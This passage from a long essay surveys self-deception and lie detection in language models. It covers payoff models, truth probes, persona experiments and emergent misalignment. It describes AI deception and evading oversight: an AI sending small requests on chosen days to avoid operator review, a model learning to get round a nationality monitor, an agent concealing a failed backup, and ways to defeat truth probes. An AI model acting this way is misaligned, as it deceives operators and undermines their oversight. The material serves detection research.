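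Mele also argues that an incentive can steer a person's behaviour without the person representing, even unconsciously, that it does. In an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky, people held a forearm in cold water until they couldn't bear it. They were then told that a change in tolerance in one direction was a sign of a healthy heart, and they repeated the test. Most shifted their tolerance in the healthy direction and denied having tried to. Quattrone and Tversky inferred that many of them unconsciously knew what they were doing. Mele thinks that wanting a healthy heart, and believing that the change would be a good sign, is enough to explain the shift.

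### Why being watched might favour belief

The biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others. If listeners get better at spotting liars, people who don't know they are lying have an advantage. Von Hippel and Trivers (2011) list three benefits in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*. A self-deceiver doesn't show the cues that go with conscious deceit. They also avoid the mental effort a conscious liar makes to keep the lie consistent with the concealed truth. And if the falsehood is discovered, people may punish an honest mistake less than a lie.

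Von Hippel and Trivers argue that a false belief might be useful to a deceiver, but they propose that the truth survives in unconscious memories and attitudes, separate from the conscious ones. Mele points out that an unconscious true belief does nothing to help the deceiver and might produce telltale signs of its own, as Gur and Sackeim's experiments were supposed to show. If selection really favoured subtle deceivers, it should have favoured people who never form the true belief, which would leave less for a lie detector to find.

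Other critics doubt that the argument works. Most people are poor lie detectors, according to research that the Stanford Encyclopedia cites, so liars may never have faced much pressure to hide their lies better. Self-deceivers often fool only themselves, and some data suggest that others trust them less. A deceiver who disregards the truth might do as well as one who believes the falsehood, without the harm of holding a false belief.

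Pinker (2011), in *Representations and Decision Rules in the Theory of Self-Deception*, accepts the argument where there is an audience to fool, but explains why it fails elsewhere. Suppose a man keeps dressing too warmly. He could tamper with his thermometer so that it reads 70°F when the temperature is 65°F, and he would dress correctly. But he also uses the thermometer to decide when to bring in his plants. On a freezing night it would read 35°F, and he would leave them out to die. He would do better to change his rule about sweaters. When several decisions depend on the same information, it is safer to correct the decision rule than the information. Pinker adds that if only one decision depends on it, there is no need for a separate representation, because a stimulus could trigger the response directly.

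That last case is close to a reflexive falsehood. Pinker's argument therefore gives a reason to expect that some deceivers will know the truth but say something else, and that others will never consult the truth. Adopting a false belief has greater disadvantages, so a deceiver should do it only if somebody is checking for the true belief.

### Experiments on self-persuasion

The selection argument predicts that people will become more convinced of a claim when they expect to have to persuade others of it. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), which reports two experiments with 688 participants in total. Everyone took an intelligence test. Some then learned that they could earn money by persuading other participants, who acted as employers, that they had done well on it. The control group did not know about this stage.

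Before any persuasion took place, participants privately stated the probability that they were among the top two in their group. The researchers paid them in a way that rewarded accuracy. In effect, each participant named the lottery odds that they would find exactly as attractive as winning the same prize if they were in the top two. Someone who thought they had a 60% chance of being in the top two but said 80% could miss out on a lottery with a 70% chance of winning, and so would do worse on average than if they had answered truthfully.

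This matters because someone who boasts to an employer may simply be lying, whereas exaggerating here only loses the participant money. The informed group, which expected to persuade, was still significantly more overconfident. In a 2016 working paper on the experiment, Schwardmann and van der Weele put the difference at 50%. For example, if the control group overestimated its chances by 10 percentage points, the informed group would have overestimated them by 15. The informed group also responded less to objective feedback about its performance, much as Mele would expect.

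Random noise in the feedback made some participants more confident than others for no good reason, and these participants were more persuasive face to face. Similarly, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that participants who expected to persuade others overestimated their performance more, searched for information in a way that brought them more flattering results, and persuaded better because they were more confident. Outside the laboratory, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022) reported that competitive debaters, assigned to a side at random, drifted towards believing factual claims that favoured it.

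This is the best evidence that an incentive to convince others changes beliefs as well as statements. But the participants in the intelligence tests started with only an uncertain estimate of their rank, which they moved in a convenient direction. The experiments don't show that someone who has just read the correct answer can stop believing it because they want to convince a listener. A model would have to do that to believe its own false report about a test result in its context.

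### When does believing the falsehood pay?

A small model makes the conditions more precise. Suppose a deceiver gains G if it gets a false claim accepted, and loses L if a detector flags the claim. As before, r and f are the rates at which the detector flags statements with and without retained truth. A deceiver that believes the claim will also make mistakes elsewhere. Let n be the number of its other decisions that depend on the belief, and c the average cost of getting one wrong. The expected payoffs are:

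knowing lie = G − r·L

sincere falsehood = G − f·L − n·c

honesty = 0

Believing the falsehood pays better than lying when

(r − f)·L > n·c

or in words, when the extra penalty that a knowing liar can expect exceeds the cost of acting on a false belief. With G = 20, L = 100, f = 0.01 and c = 2, the results are:

| Detection rate r | Other decisions n | Knowing lie | Sincere falsehood | Best option |
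|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 15 | 17 | Sincere falsehood |
| 0.05 | 5 | 15 | 9 | Knowing lie |
| 0.60 | 5 | −40 | 9 | Sincere falsehood |
| 0.60 | 20 | −40 | −21 | Honesty |

The two rows with n = 5 differ only in the detector. With the better detector, lying is no longer worthwhile, but the deceiver switches to believing the falsehood instead of becoming honest. If every deceiver did the same, recall would fall from 5% to 1%, because the better detector would have no lies left to find. With r = 0.60, honesty becomes the best option once at least ten other decisions depend on the belief.

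So false beliefs should be most common about isolated facts that matter to the listener and to little else. The previous argument, that competent deception needs the truth, is strongest for falsehoods that would damage a long-running scheme if the deceiver believed them.

The table leaves out the reflexive falsehood. It carries neither the liar's penalty nor the penalty for holding a false belief, so its payoff is G − f·L, or 19 in every row. On these numbers, that is higher than the payoff of either alternative. But a reflex covers only the cue that triggered it, so a listener who asks three follow-up questions may get inconsistent answers.

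### Self-deception in a model's reasoning

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) suggests that self-deception may already have begun to appear in language models. Its evidence is unfaithful reasoning, in which the chain of thought misstates how the model reached its answer. In one of the experiments it cites from Turpin and colleagues, the correct option in every example question was (a), and the model then gave convoluted arguments that (a) was also correct for a new question.

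Another experiment used pairs of stories that differed only in who did what. In one pair, a Black man and a White woman approach the narrator. He asks about prices while she fidgets with her pockets in one version, and they swap roles in the other. Asked who was trying to buy drugs, GPT-3.5 named the Black man both times, and neither explanation gave race as a reason. The explanation was that asking about prices suggests a buyer when he did that, and that he might be looking for money or drugs when he fidgeted.

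This resembles Sam's handling of the evidence about Sally, since the same fact counts for or against a conclusion depending on which conclusion is wanted. But GPT-3.5 may not want any conclusion. Mele distinguishes biases that a motive produces from "cold" ones, such as giving too much weight to vivid information. A stereotype absorbed from training text, or a habit of answering (a), looks like a cold bias. The case for self-deception would be stronger if a reward for the conclusion had shaped the reasoning. Park and colleagues concede that self-deception is difficult to separate from ordinary error.

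The experiments also measured only what the model wrote. By the end of its argument, the model may have represented the man's guilt as true, the question as unanswerable, or neither. Park and colleagues recommend lie detectors that read a model's internal states, and mention strategic deception and sycophancy as targets. Such a detector would help with unfaithful reasoning only if the model had not come to represent its argument's conclusion as true.

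### Deception from steps that are not deceptive

Some alignment researchers have a different worry, which doesn't require the system to reason badly. They imagine developers training an AI until it abandons any line of thought that resembles deceiving its operators. The AI designs experiments for a laboratory that people run. Long sets of instructions come back late because the operators are reviewing them, and the AI notices the delay. Whenever it starts to think about avoiding review, its training makes it drop the thought.

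The AI has other ways of dealing with obstacles, though. One is to translate a difficult problem into a network of nodes and weighted links, which it does all the time for strategy games and routing. It does the same with the delays and finds that the quickest path is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen small requests first. The instructions now get through with less scrutiny. Every step was a useful, general technique, so training the AI never to use these techniques would also ruin it as a problem-solver.

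The argument depends on whether avoiding review would really help with the task, not on the AI's character. If it would, a system that is good at finding whatever helps will tend to find that too. Proponents admit that the details of the story are fanciful, and the argument is about future systems and has no experimental evidence to support it.

The AI in this story also has the relevant information, so it does not quite hold a false belief. The abstract network includes the operators and how carefully each of them checks, but in a form that neither the AI's training nor an ordinary probe would connect with deceit. The AI lacks the thought that it is deceiving anyone. If an operator asked whether it was trying to avoid review, it might sincerely answer no, like the people in the cold-water experiment who denied having tried to change their tolerance. A truth probe should pass that answer,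 so a detector would have to recognise the plan by its effect on the operators.

### What carries over to gradient descent

Developers train models by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error or increase its reward. Like natural selection, gradient descent favours whatever worked, but several premises of the argument from human evolution change when the argument is applied to models.

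Trivers's argument applies only when an audience punishes lies. People face such an audience all their lives, but a model faces one only if developers use lie detection results in training, for instance by lowering the reward for flagged answers. Using a probe purely for monitoring creates no pressure for the model to believe its falsehoods, although developers who discard every model that fails the probe still apply some selection.

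When a probe's output is used in training, the pressure on beliefs is more direct than it was in human evolution. Pinker points out that natural selection acts on behaviour and not directly on the internal process that produces it, whereas a penalty based on activations does act on that process. But the easiest way to reduce the penalty might be to move the model's representation of the truth to where the probe can't read it, in which case the model would still retain the truth.

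The benefits of self-deception for humans apply only partly to language models. A model has no physical signs of nervousness to hide, and its text need not show any nerves. It also does roughly the same amount of computation for each token whether or not it is lying, so it is doubtful that self-deception saves effort. But leniency towards honest mistakes applies fully, because a detector that passes sincere falsehoods is lenient by design.

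Pinker's objection about shared information is in one respect stronger for models, because a fact stored in the weights may be used in thousands of tasks. Corrupting that fact would raise the error on all of them, so training should be more likely to change what the model says than to change the stored fact. Consistent with this, Huan and colleagues stopped a model from lying by switching off a dozen attention heads.

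The objection is weaker in another respect. A person who believes a falsehood still believes it in other situations, but a model can represent something as true in one conversation and not in the next. In the payoff model, n would then count only the decisions within that conversation, and the payoff lost by believing the falsehood could be very small. The fictional cloud provider's model could be an example, since its persona may not have believed it had a hidden goal when talking to free-tier users.

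The payoff model also compares finished strategies, whereas gradient descent takes small steps from the network's current state. Training can therefore settle on deliberate lying because the first improvements led there, even if sincerely believing the falsehood would have a higher payoff. A network that represents the truth well at the start of training and can easily say something else seems more likely to begin by lying than by coming to believe the falsehood.

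Mele's account applies best to language models, since it requires neither a plan to deceive oneself nor a hidden second belief. If training rewards chains of thought that end in a convenient conclusion, it can strengthen the habits of selecting and interpreting evidence that lead there, and the model may then persuade itself again in each conversation. These habits need evidence that is open to interpretation. A model that has just read a failed test result in a log has much less room for interpretation than one that is estimating when a project will be finished.

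## The view that a model may have no settled belief

The arguments about retained truth and self-deception differ on what a deceptive model believes, but both require that it believe something. Some philosophers and AI researchers think there is sometimes no determinate answer to whether a model believes a statement. If they are right, some false statements are neither lies nor sincere falsehoods, and k, the share of deceptive statements with retained truth, has no exact value.

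Suppose a model makes 1,000 deceptive statements. It clearly retains the truth in 500 of them and clearly doesn't in 300, while the other 200 are indeterminate. A detector flags 475 of the 500, 3 of the 300 and 40 of the 200, for a total of 518 regardless of how the indeterminate statements are classified. If those 200 don't count as lies, k is 0.5 and the detector catches 95% of lies. If they do count, k is 0.7 and it catches 73.6%. Improving the probe would not settle which figure is correct.

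### Belief as something stored and belief as a pattern

Many philosophers think of a belief as something stored in the mind. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), Kai reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites, gives it no thought for several days, and recalls it while watching a video about molluscs. On this representational account, Kai has the belief all along because Kai's memory contains a representation that Kai can recall, draw conclusions from and use in deciding what to do.

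If a model stores its beliefs, a probe could find them in the model's activations. But information about the truth that a probe finds counts as a belief only if the model also uses it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defines belief in terms of behaviour. Taking what he calls the intentional stance means predicting what a system will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. If Heddy boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls, we can make sense of these acts together by attributing to her the belief that a hurricane may be coming. Dennett holds that having the belief consists in fitting such a pattern. He accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess program would then have beliefs too, for example that its opponent won't give up a rook for a pawn.

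Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compares beliefs to centers of gravity and counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point. His example is a picture of five black bars, made of ten rows of ninety dots and printed six times with different amounts of random noise. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. "Five bars, except for these dots" describes a real pattern as long as the description, including the exceptions, takes fewer than 900 bits.

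The test extends naturally to a model's answers. Suppose researchers ask a model the same yes-or-no question in 1,000 contexts, and a share e of its answers departs at random from the usual one. The shortest description of the answers then takes about 1,000·H(e) bits, where

H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

If 1% of a model's 1,000 answers depart from its usual answer in no particular pattern, specifying which ones takes about 81 bits, and "the model believes the usual answer" is an excellent summary. With 25% exceptions it takes 811 bits, and with 50% it takes 1,000, so the summary saves nothing. Between these extremes, people could reasonably disagree about whether the model has the belief. If the exceptions follow a rule, such as the model changing its answer only for a competitor's staff, a short description like "believes it, and misleads competitors" still works.

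Dennett and Davidson both hold that incompatible interpretations can fit someone's behaviour equally well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there may then be no fact about which is correct. Eric Schwitzgebel describes cases of "in-between belief", which he thinks dispositional accounts handle better than representational ones. Moore and Botterill (2023) reject his dispositional account in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*.

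If belief is a pattern, a probe can provide evidence about what a model believes but can't settle it. Smith and colleagues, who follow Dennett, think an explicit representation may be enough for a belief but isn't necessary, so a model could believe something that it doesn't store in any one place.

### Two early probes and the word "not"

On either account, a method for reading a model's beliefs should give the same result when the wording changes slightly. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested two early methods on LLaMA 30b, an open model from Meta, and found that neither did.

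Azaria and Mitchell had trained small neural networks on activations from labeled statements about subjects such as animals, companies and chemical elements, then tested them on a subject left out of training. Levinstein and Herrmann's reconstruction was 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts. When they negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%.

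A probe that had learned nothing would score about 50%. One that classified each statement as if the "not" were absent would get nearly every negated statement wrong. The scores below 50% suggest that these probes partly ignored the word.

The other method, from Burns and colleagues, needs no labels. Contrast-Consistent Search takes a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise

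(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The squared bracket is small when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The min term is small when one score is close to 0, which stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Scores of 0.6 and 0.4 produce a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 produce 0.0001.

The formula does not refer to truth, however, so a probe can also achieve a very low loss by giving 0.99 to every plain statement and 0.01 to every negated one. The probes did roughly this. At one layer, for example, plain statements scored 0.990 on average and negated ones 0.012. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, even after Levinstein and Herrmann applied the original method's correction for grammatical form.

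They expect more varied training data to help with negation, but they see a deeper problem. Researchers can train only on statements they can label with confidence, and on those statements truth coincides with many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online. Consistency doesn't single out truth either. The probabilities that a statement is true and that it is false add up to 1, but so do the probabilities that it is "true and commonly believed" and that it is "false or not commonly believed".

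Even an accurate probe might not be detecting a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster reverses everything the uncle predicts and does very well. These forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe them and goes on buying stocks according to his own. Similarly, a probe could extract the truth about a statement from a model's activations even if the model never uses that information.

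### Why belief is still an empirical question

Levinstein and Herrmann leave open whether language models have beliefs, calling the question "largely an empirical matter". They reject the argument, made by critics such as Murray Shanahan, that a basic language model's internal mechanisms can't be sensitive to truth because the model only predicts which words follow which. They say this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit, but she still needs beliefs about companies to make one. In the same way, tracking the truth might help a model to predict text. But they also cite evolutionary models in which forming beliefs brings no advantage, so the possible usefulness of belief doesn't guarantee that a language model has any.

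The usual way to measure what people believe is to offer them a bet. Someone who would rather have a dollar if P is true than a dollar if Q is true thinks P is more likely. A model can't collect the dollar and may have no preference for receiving it, so *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) looks for beliefs in the model's activations and proposes four requirements that a representation should meet to count as a belief.

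| Requirement | What it demands | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readout is mostly right about facts the model should know | Other properties coincide with truth on those facts |
| Coherence | Negations, rephrasings and combinations get scores that fit together | Both early methods failed on negations |
| Uniformity | The same readout works across subjects | Marks and Tegmark found cases where the truth direction seemed to differ between plain and negated statements about cities |
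| Use | The model relies on the representation to choose its output | Researchers need some idea of what the model is trying to do |

The requirement that a model use the representation excludes cases like the uncle's reversed predictions. In one illustration, researchers alter a model's activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then recommends taking a newspaper into the rain instead of an umbrella, that is evidence that it was using the representation.

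A representation can meet each requirement more or less fully. It might work across subjects but change when someone rephrases the sentence. Herrmann and Levinstein think that if nothing in a model meets the requirements, it would not be helpful to describe the model as having beliefs. Partial success is more awkward for a lie detector, because its score might reflect a belief on one subject and something else on the next. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, also criticise the assumptions behind existing truth probes, and propose a probe with more than two possible labels.

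### When a probe and an answer disagree

Several early studies interpreted a mismatch between a probe and a model's answer as something like deception. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this interpretation in the older models GPT2-XL and GPT-J. It compared the probability a model assigned to each answer with the score of a linear probe on the model's final layer. In one example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer assigns a 70% probability to "yes", while the probe favours "no".

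*Cognitive Dissonance: Why Do Language Model Outputs Disagree with Internal Representations of Truthfulness?* distinguishes three explanations for disagreement between a model's answers and a probe of its internal representations. In confabulation, the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe is unsure. In heterogeneity, the model and the probe each do better on different questions. The paper uses "deception" only for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong, and the term is not meant to imply intent.

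In most disagreements, the probe or the model was uncertain. Confident contradictions were rare on two of the three question sets, and on the third, CREAK, the probes also made many errors. On science questions, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate and the probe's were 88.6%. A suitably weighted average of their probabilities reached 90.5%, so each must have carried some information that the other lacked.

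These results don't show how often a current model lies. Nobody had given GPT-J a reason to lie, and its answers on CREAK were 50.4% accurate, no better than guessing. Liu and colleagues also thought that better prompts would substantially change the mix of disagreements. Still, confabulation is a plausible description of how a model with no settled belief behaves. It gives a firm answer although its activations hardly favour either answer, and a truth probe would give the one it chose a middling score.

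### Stick insects, dogs and poker players

Uncertainty about belief matters most when a false statement might be part of a plan. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect is at the lowest level, because its body misleads predators whatever the insect does. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, misleads its owner through its behaviour, but it may simply have learned that whining gets it outside. A poker player bluffs to influence the opponent's beliefs, and would act differently against an opponent who thought differently.

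Smith and colleagues want detectors that catch deception like the poker player's. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who clearly isn't fooled, conditioning is the better explanation.

Models can be ambiguous in the same way. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model summarised loan applications and another instance of it made the decisions. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from disfavoured backgrounds more critically. The model may have planned to get around the monitor, or it may have acquired a habit of harsher wording without representing the reason. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, because the task was narrow, but the summaries fit both explanations.

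### Belief, desire and action

People usually resolve such ambiguities by considering belief, desire and action together. Smith and colleagues call these a triad, because an observer who knows two of them can often infer the third. If a hungry dog heads for the kitchen table, it probably believes there is food on it. The inference is easy because animals' desires are easy to guess. Researchers are unsure what desires, if any, to attribute to a language model, so they must infer both its desires and its beliefs from its actions.

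What a chatbot does is produce text. If a person calls a bridge safe and then drives the long way round, the detour is evidence against the statement. If a chatbot calls the bridge safe in one conversation and unsafe in another, neither sentence has a better claim to be its real belief. At least three attributions predict that it will say "safe":

- It believes the bridge is unsafe and wants to reassure the user.
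- It believes the bridge is safe and wants to inform the user.
- It has no view about the bridge and produces the kind of reply that users tend to like.

Further questions might not show whether a model believes what it says. Consistent answers across rephrasings are often good evidence of belief, but a model maintaining a lie may also answer consistently. Researchers can try other contexts, but a new context can change the belief, as apparently happened when a system prompt described Gemini as Qwen.

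Nor can a probe settle the matter alone, since checking it requires examples in which the model's belief is already known.

### Deception with no shared cause

A deception probe also needs deceptive responses to have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues' lookup table is an extreme case where they have nothing in common. If the table retrieves each response with a scrambled code computed from the prompt, a classifier trained on the codes of a thousand deceptive responses would presumably learn nothing that helps it recognize another. A monitor could detect a false response only by checking it against the right answer. A complete table is physically impossible, since even one for GPT-3 would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

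Their chess example is more realistic. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece to open an attack by the piece behind it. A program may do this so often that opponents learn to expect it, although nothing inside the program represents a discovered attack. Each time, it searches through possible moves and the opponent's replies, and the search happens to select that move. A model could similarly work out each misleading reply from its likely consequences, without any component that is active whenever it deceives.

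Smith and colleagues don't think that language models literally work this way, although models that reason in activations rather than words might come closer. The example is also more of a problem for deception probes than for truth probes. A chess program that doesn't represent a discovered attack still represents where the pieces are, and a deceptive model that doesn't represent deceit may still represent the fact it is hiding. Only the lookup table contains nothing for either kind of probe to detect.

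### What actions add

Agents use tools and change files as well as talk, so their actions can supply some of the missing evidence. Smith and colleagues consider an action that contradicts what the agent asserts to be the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. Suppose a coding agent reports that a backup succeeded, but makes another copy before deleting the original files. Both the report and the extra copy make sense if the agent believes the backup failed and wants to hide this. The extra copy would need another explanation if the agent believed its own report.

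The agent may make an extra copy out of habit, for instance. Researchers could test this by checking whether it also does so after backups that succeeded. Such checks are difficult in natural settings, where Smith and colleagues expect more competing explanations than in simple conversations. For example, training can reward an agent for convincing an automated grader, and the agent may learn to do so by reflex. In late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that models of the time did not deceive strategically at all in natural settings.

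Actions also leave some beliefs undetermined. The extra copy is evidence of what the agent believed when it made the copy, but it may have discovered the failure after writing the report. An agent that thinks its environment is fictional may treat its tool calls as part of the story. Many statements have no bearing on the task, so an agent that denies having a hidden goal while it sorts invoices may do nothing that depends on whether the denial is true. Actions are most informative about files, tests and tools, and for these the transcript often already contains what the agent had read.

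Smith and colleagues also suggest a way to test a detector without settling what the models believe. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying sometimes helps, and only one of them has access to the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the games, the detector is giving it useful information. But that information may not be about lies. In the party game Werewolf, where the werewolves must conceal their role, a detector could help just by recognising who is a werewolf.

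## Does playing a character change what a model represents as true?

If a model calls a bridge safe in one conversation and unsafe in the next, it may have no settled view of the bridge, or it may be playing a different character each time. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that characters are basic to how language models behave. A model learning to predict text learns to simulate the many people and fictional characters who appear in that text. Later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant, which users normally talk to. The paper likens the language model itself to an actor or author with a huge range of characters.

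Comparing a model to an actor doesn't settle whether the model still represents the truth while playing a character, which is what matters for lie detection. An actor playing Charles Darwin still knows about DNA. If a model playing Darwin also continues to represent the truth, a truth probe should give his outdated claims low scores. But the text that sets up the character is also part of the context from which the model works out everything else, so the model could represent Darwin's claims as true until the conversation ends.

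It is also unclear whose beliefs these would be. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, list three candidates: the underlying network, a single running instance of it, and the persona. They asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of several hundred cases, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. For the most capable models, a single degree of belief inferred from some of the answers predicted the others well. When they let a model reason for a while and then continued it along separate branches, they found its beliefs had changed meaningfully during the reasoning. They conclude that attributing a belief to one instance, rather than to the whole network, is sometimes useful.

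### Darwin and the luminiferous aether

Sturgeon and colleagues looked for changes of belief in 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they generated 120 false claims that the person would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and 120 false claims on similar topics that the person would have rejected. A change in worldview should raise the probe's scores only for the claims that the person would have believed, whereas a general tendency to score falsehoods as more true would raise them for both sets.

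The lightest methods of inducing a persona did not change the model's weights. Sturgeon and colleagues either described the character in the system prompt or put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context without naming the person. In-character finetuning changed the weights by training the model on 300 questions with answers in the persona's voice. Darwin's questions included who he was and which smell brought back memories, so this training taught his manner more directly than his science.

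Character training was the most thorough method. Another model wrote answers that followed a short description of the persona's voice and worldview, and the model being trained learned to prefer these to its own out-of-character answers. It then learned from descriptions of itself written in character.

To measure the effect, Sturgeon and colleagues put each claim in a message from the user and read the activations at its last token. They rescaled the probe's raw scores so that they could compare different models:

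calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here s is the raw score for a claim, and F and T are the average raw scores for ordinary false and true statements. An average false statement therefore gets 0 and an average true one gets 1. If F = −4 and T = 4, a claim with a raw score of −1 has a calibrated score of 0.375. If training raises the raw score to −0.6, the calibrated score rises by 0.05 to 0.425.

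They also tested whether the model acted on the claims. In one test, they made the model assert a claim in character and then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, they asked a follow-up question whose answer depended on whether the claim was true. A second model judged the answers.

### Speaking in character and believing in character

With only a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character in every test, but its representation of the character's false beliefs hardly changed. For all 15 personas, the probe rated these beliefs slightly higher relative to falsehoods the character would have rejected, but the two sets of scores stayed close together. On a smaller model, Qwen 3 8B, the relative change was 0.033 on the calibrated scale.

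Training had larger effects. Sturgeon and colleagues give these headline results for Llama 3.3 70B, including a model with emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after narrow training:

| Training | Shift in truth score | Defends the claims | Reasons from the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-character finetuning | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
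| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In-character finetuning raised the average score of the persona's false beliefs to 0.43, from an implied starting point of about 0.38. True claims that the persona would also have accepted scored 0.86. The finetuned model defended those true claims 64.9% of the time, far more often than the false ones, and it often withdrew a false claim while still speaking as the character. This behavior is consistent with a model playing a character without representing the character's false beliefs as true.

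The finetuned models were also more likely to defend an individual claim when challenged if its probe score was higher. They defended about 7% of claims whose scores were one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation is weak (0.21), but it suggests that the probe detected something that affected what the models did.

Character training produced more commitment, but it was selective. The model defended 62.3% of the persona's false beliefs but only 13.5% of the falsehoods the persona would have rejected. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. A change of voice alone does not easily explain these results. Qwen 3 8B showed the same pattern more weakly, with a shift of +0.089, a defence rate of 41.6% and a reasoning rate of 53.8%.

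### How far emergent misalignment goes

The misaligned Llama model was trained on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave misaligned answers to 6% of a set of open-ended questions unrelated to medicine, up from 0% before training. The truth probe's scores rose most for claims that denied historical atrocities (+0.29) and claims that praised the people who committed them (+0.27). Scores for simple factual errors, such as Paris being the capital of Germany, rose by only 0.01.

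The headline shifts for character training (+0.124) and emergent misalignment (+0.28) measure different things, so they do not show that emergent misalignment has more than twice the effect. The character training figure comes from layer 30 and is the shift in the persona's false beliefs minus the shift in falsehoods the persona would have rejected. The emergent misalignment figure comes from layer 56 and is the average shift for the two kinds of claim about atrocities, with no control shift subtracted. At layer 56, the relative shift for character training is +0.201, while emergent misalignment moves its claims by +0.27 more than the factual controls.

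Layer 56 is also preferable because the probe transferred better to a new text format at that layer. Sturgeon and colleagues applied the probe, which was trained on plain text, to text in chat format. At layer 56 it still ranked true statements above false ones with an AUROC of 0.92, but at layers 24 to 30 it did no better than chance.

Emergent misalignment still changes what a model represents as true more than playing a character does, and other comparisons support this. Sturgeon and colleagues trained an Ada Lovelace persona with the same recipe and number of examples as a misaligned model. Her false beliefs moved by +0.17, and the misaligned model's moved by +0.44. However, the Lovelace model used simpler training than the full character method. It is also less clear what a truth score measures for praise of a dictator, which is partly a value judgement.

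Both kinds of training also rotated the direction that separates true from false, so Sturgeon and colleagues trained a fresh probe on each finetuned model. For emergent misalignment, the original model's probe gave larger shifts than the new one. For character training, the original probe gave a shift of only +0.04 at layer 56, but recalibrating it on the trained model raised this to +0.39. All of these estimates are positive, but the size of the measured change in belief depends heavily on which probe is used and how it is calibrated.

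The behavioural results are less specific than the probe results. The 56% defence rate covers all 13 categories of claim, and the misaligned model also defended ordinary factual errors that the probe still clearly classified as false. Sturgeon and colleagues describe this as a general rigidity about whatever the model has already said. The rigidity isn't absolute, since the model defended only 35% of its true statements, but it makes standing by a claim weak evidence that this model believes it.

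Even a shift of +0.28 is only a little over a quarter of the distance between an average falsehood and an average truth. In these experiments, training could shift a model's representation of a character's claims towards truth without making the model represent them as ordinary facts.

### Opposite day

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found much more dramatic changes without any training. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied each answer in turn, and read the activations at the word "Yes" or "No". A probe trained on general questions then scored both answers. To summarise the scores, they used a margin:

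margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's raw score, q is a question, a⁺ is its factual answer and a⁻ is the false one. The sum runs over all the questions in a set. If "No" scores 3 for the question about sound and "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores change to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative total means the probe rates the false answers as more factual overall.

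As a control, the researchers told the model that it was "opposite day", so it should give the opposite of each real answer, and showed it two examples. Accuracy on general questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin turned negative. It is implausible that the model now believed sound travels through a vacuum, so the probe had apparently learned to recognise the answer that the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one.

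Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day instructions, using the same factual labels for both. A direction that only tracked the expected answer would do badly on half of this data. They used the new probe for the main experiments.

### When a conversation reverses the score

One of the main experiments replayed a published conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In another, the assistant explains the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma had written neither conversation, but it processed the assistant's messages as if they were its own. By the end of both conversations, the margin for questions about the topic had turned negative, while the margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same.

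The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, and on questions about consciousness from 86.4% to 36.4%. On general questions it stayed at 95.0% after either conversation. The chakra results are easier to interpret, because the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is disputed.

One experiment used a script in which two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence of role-play, since a model that had been persuaded should not switch sides with every message.

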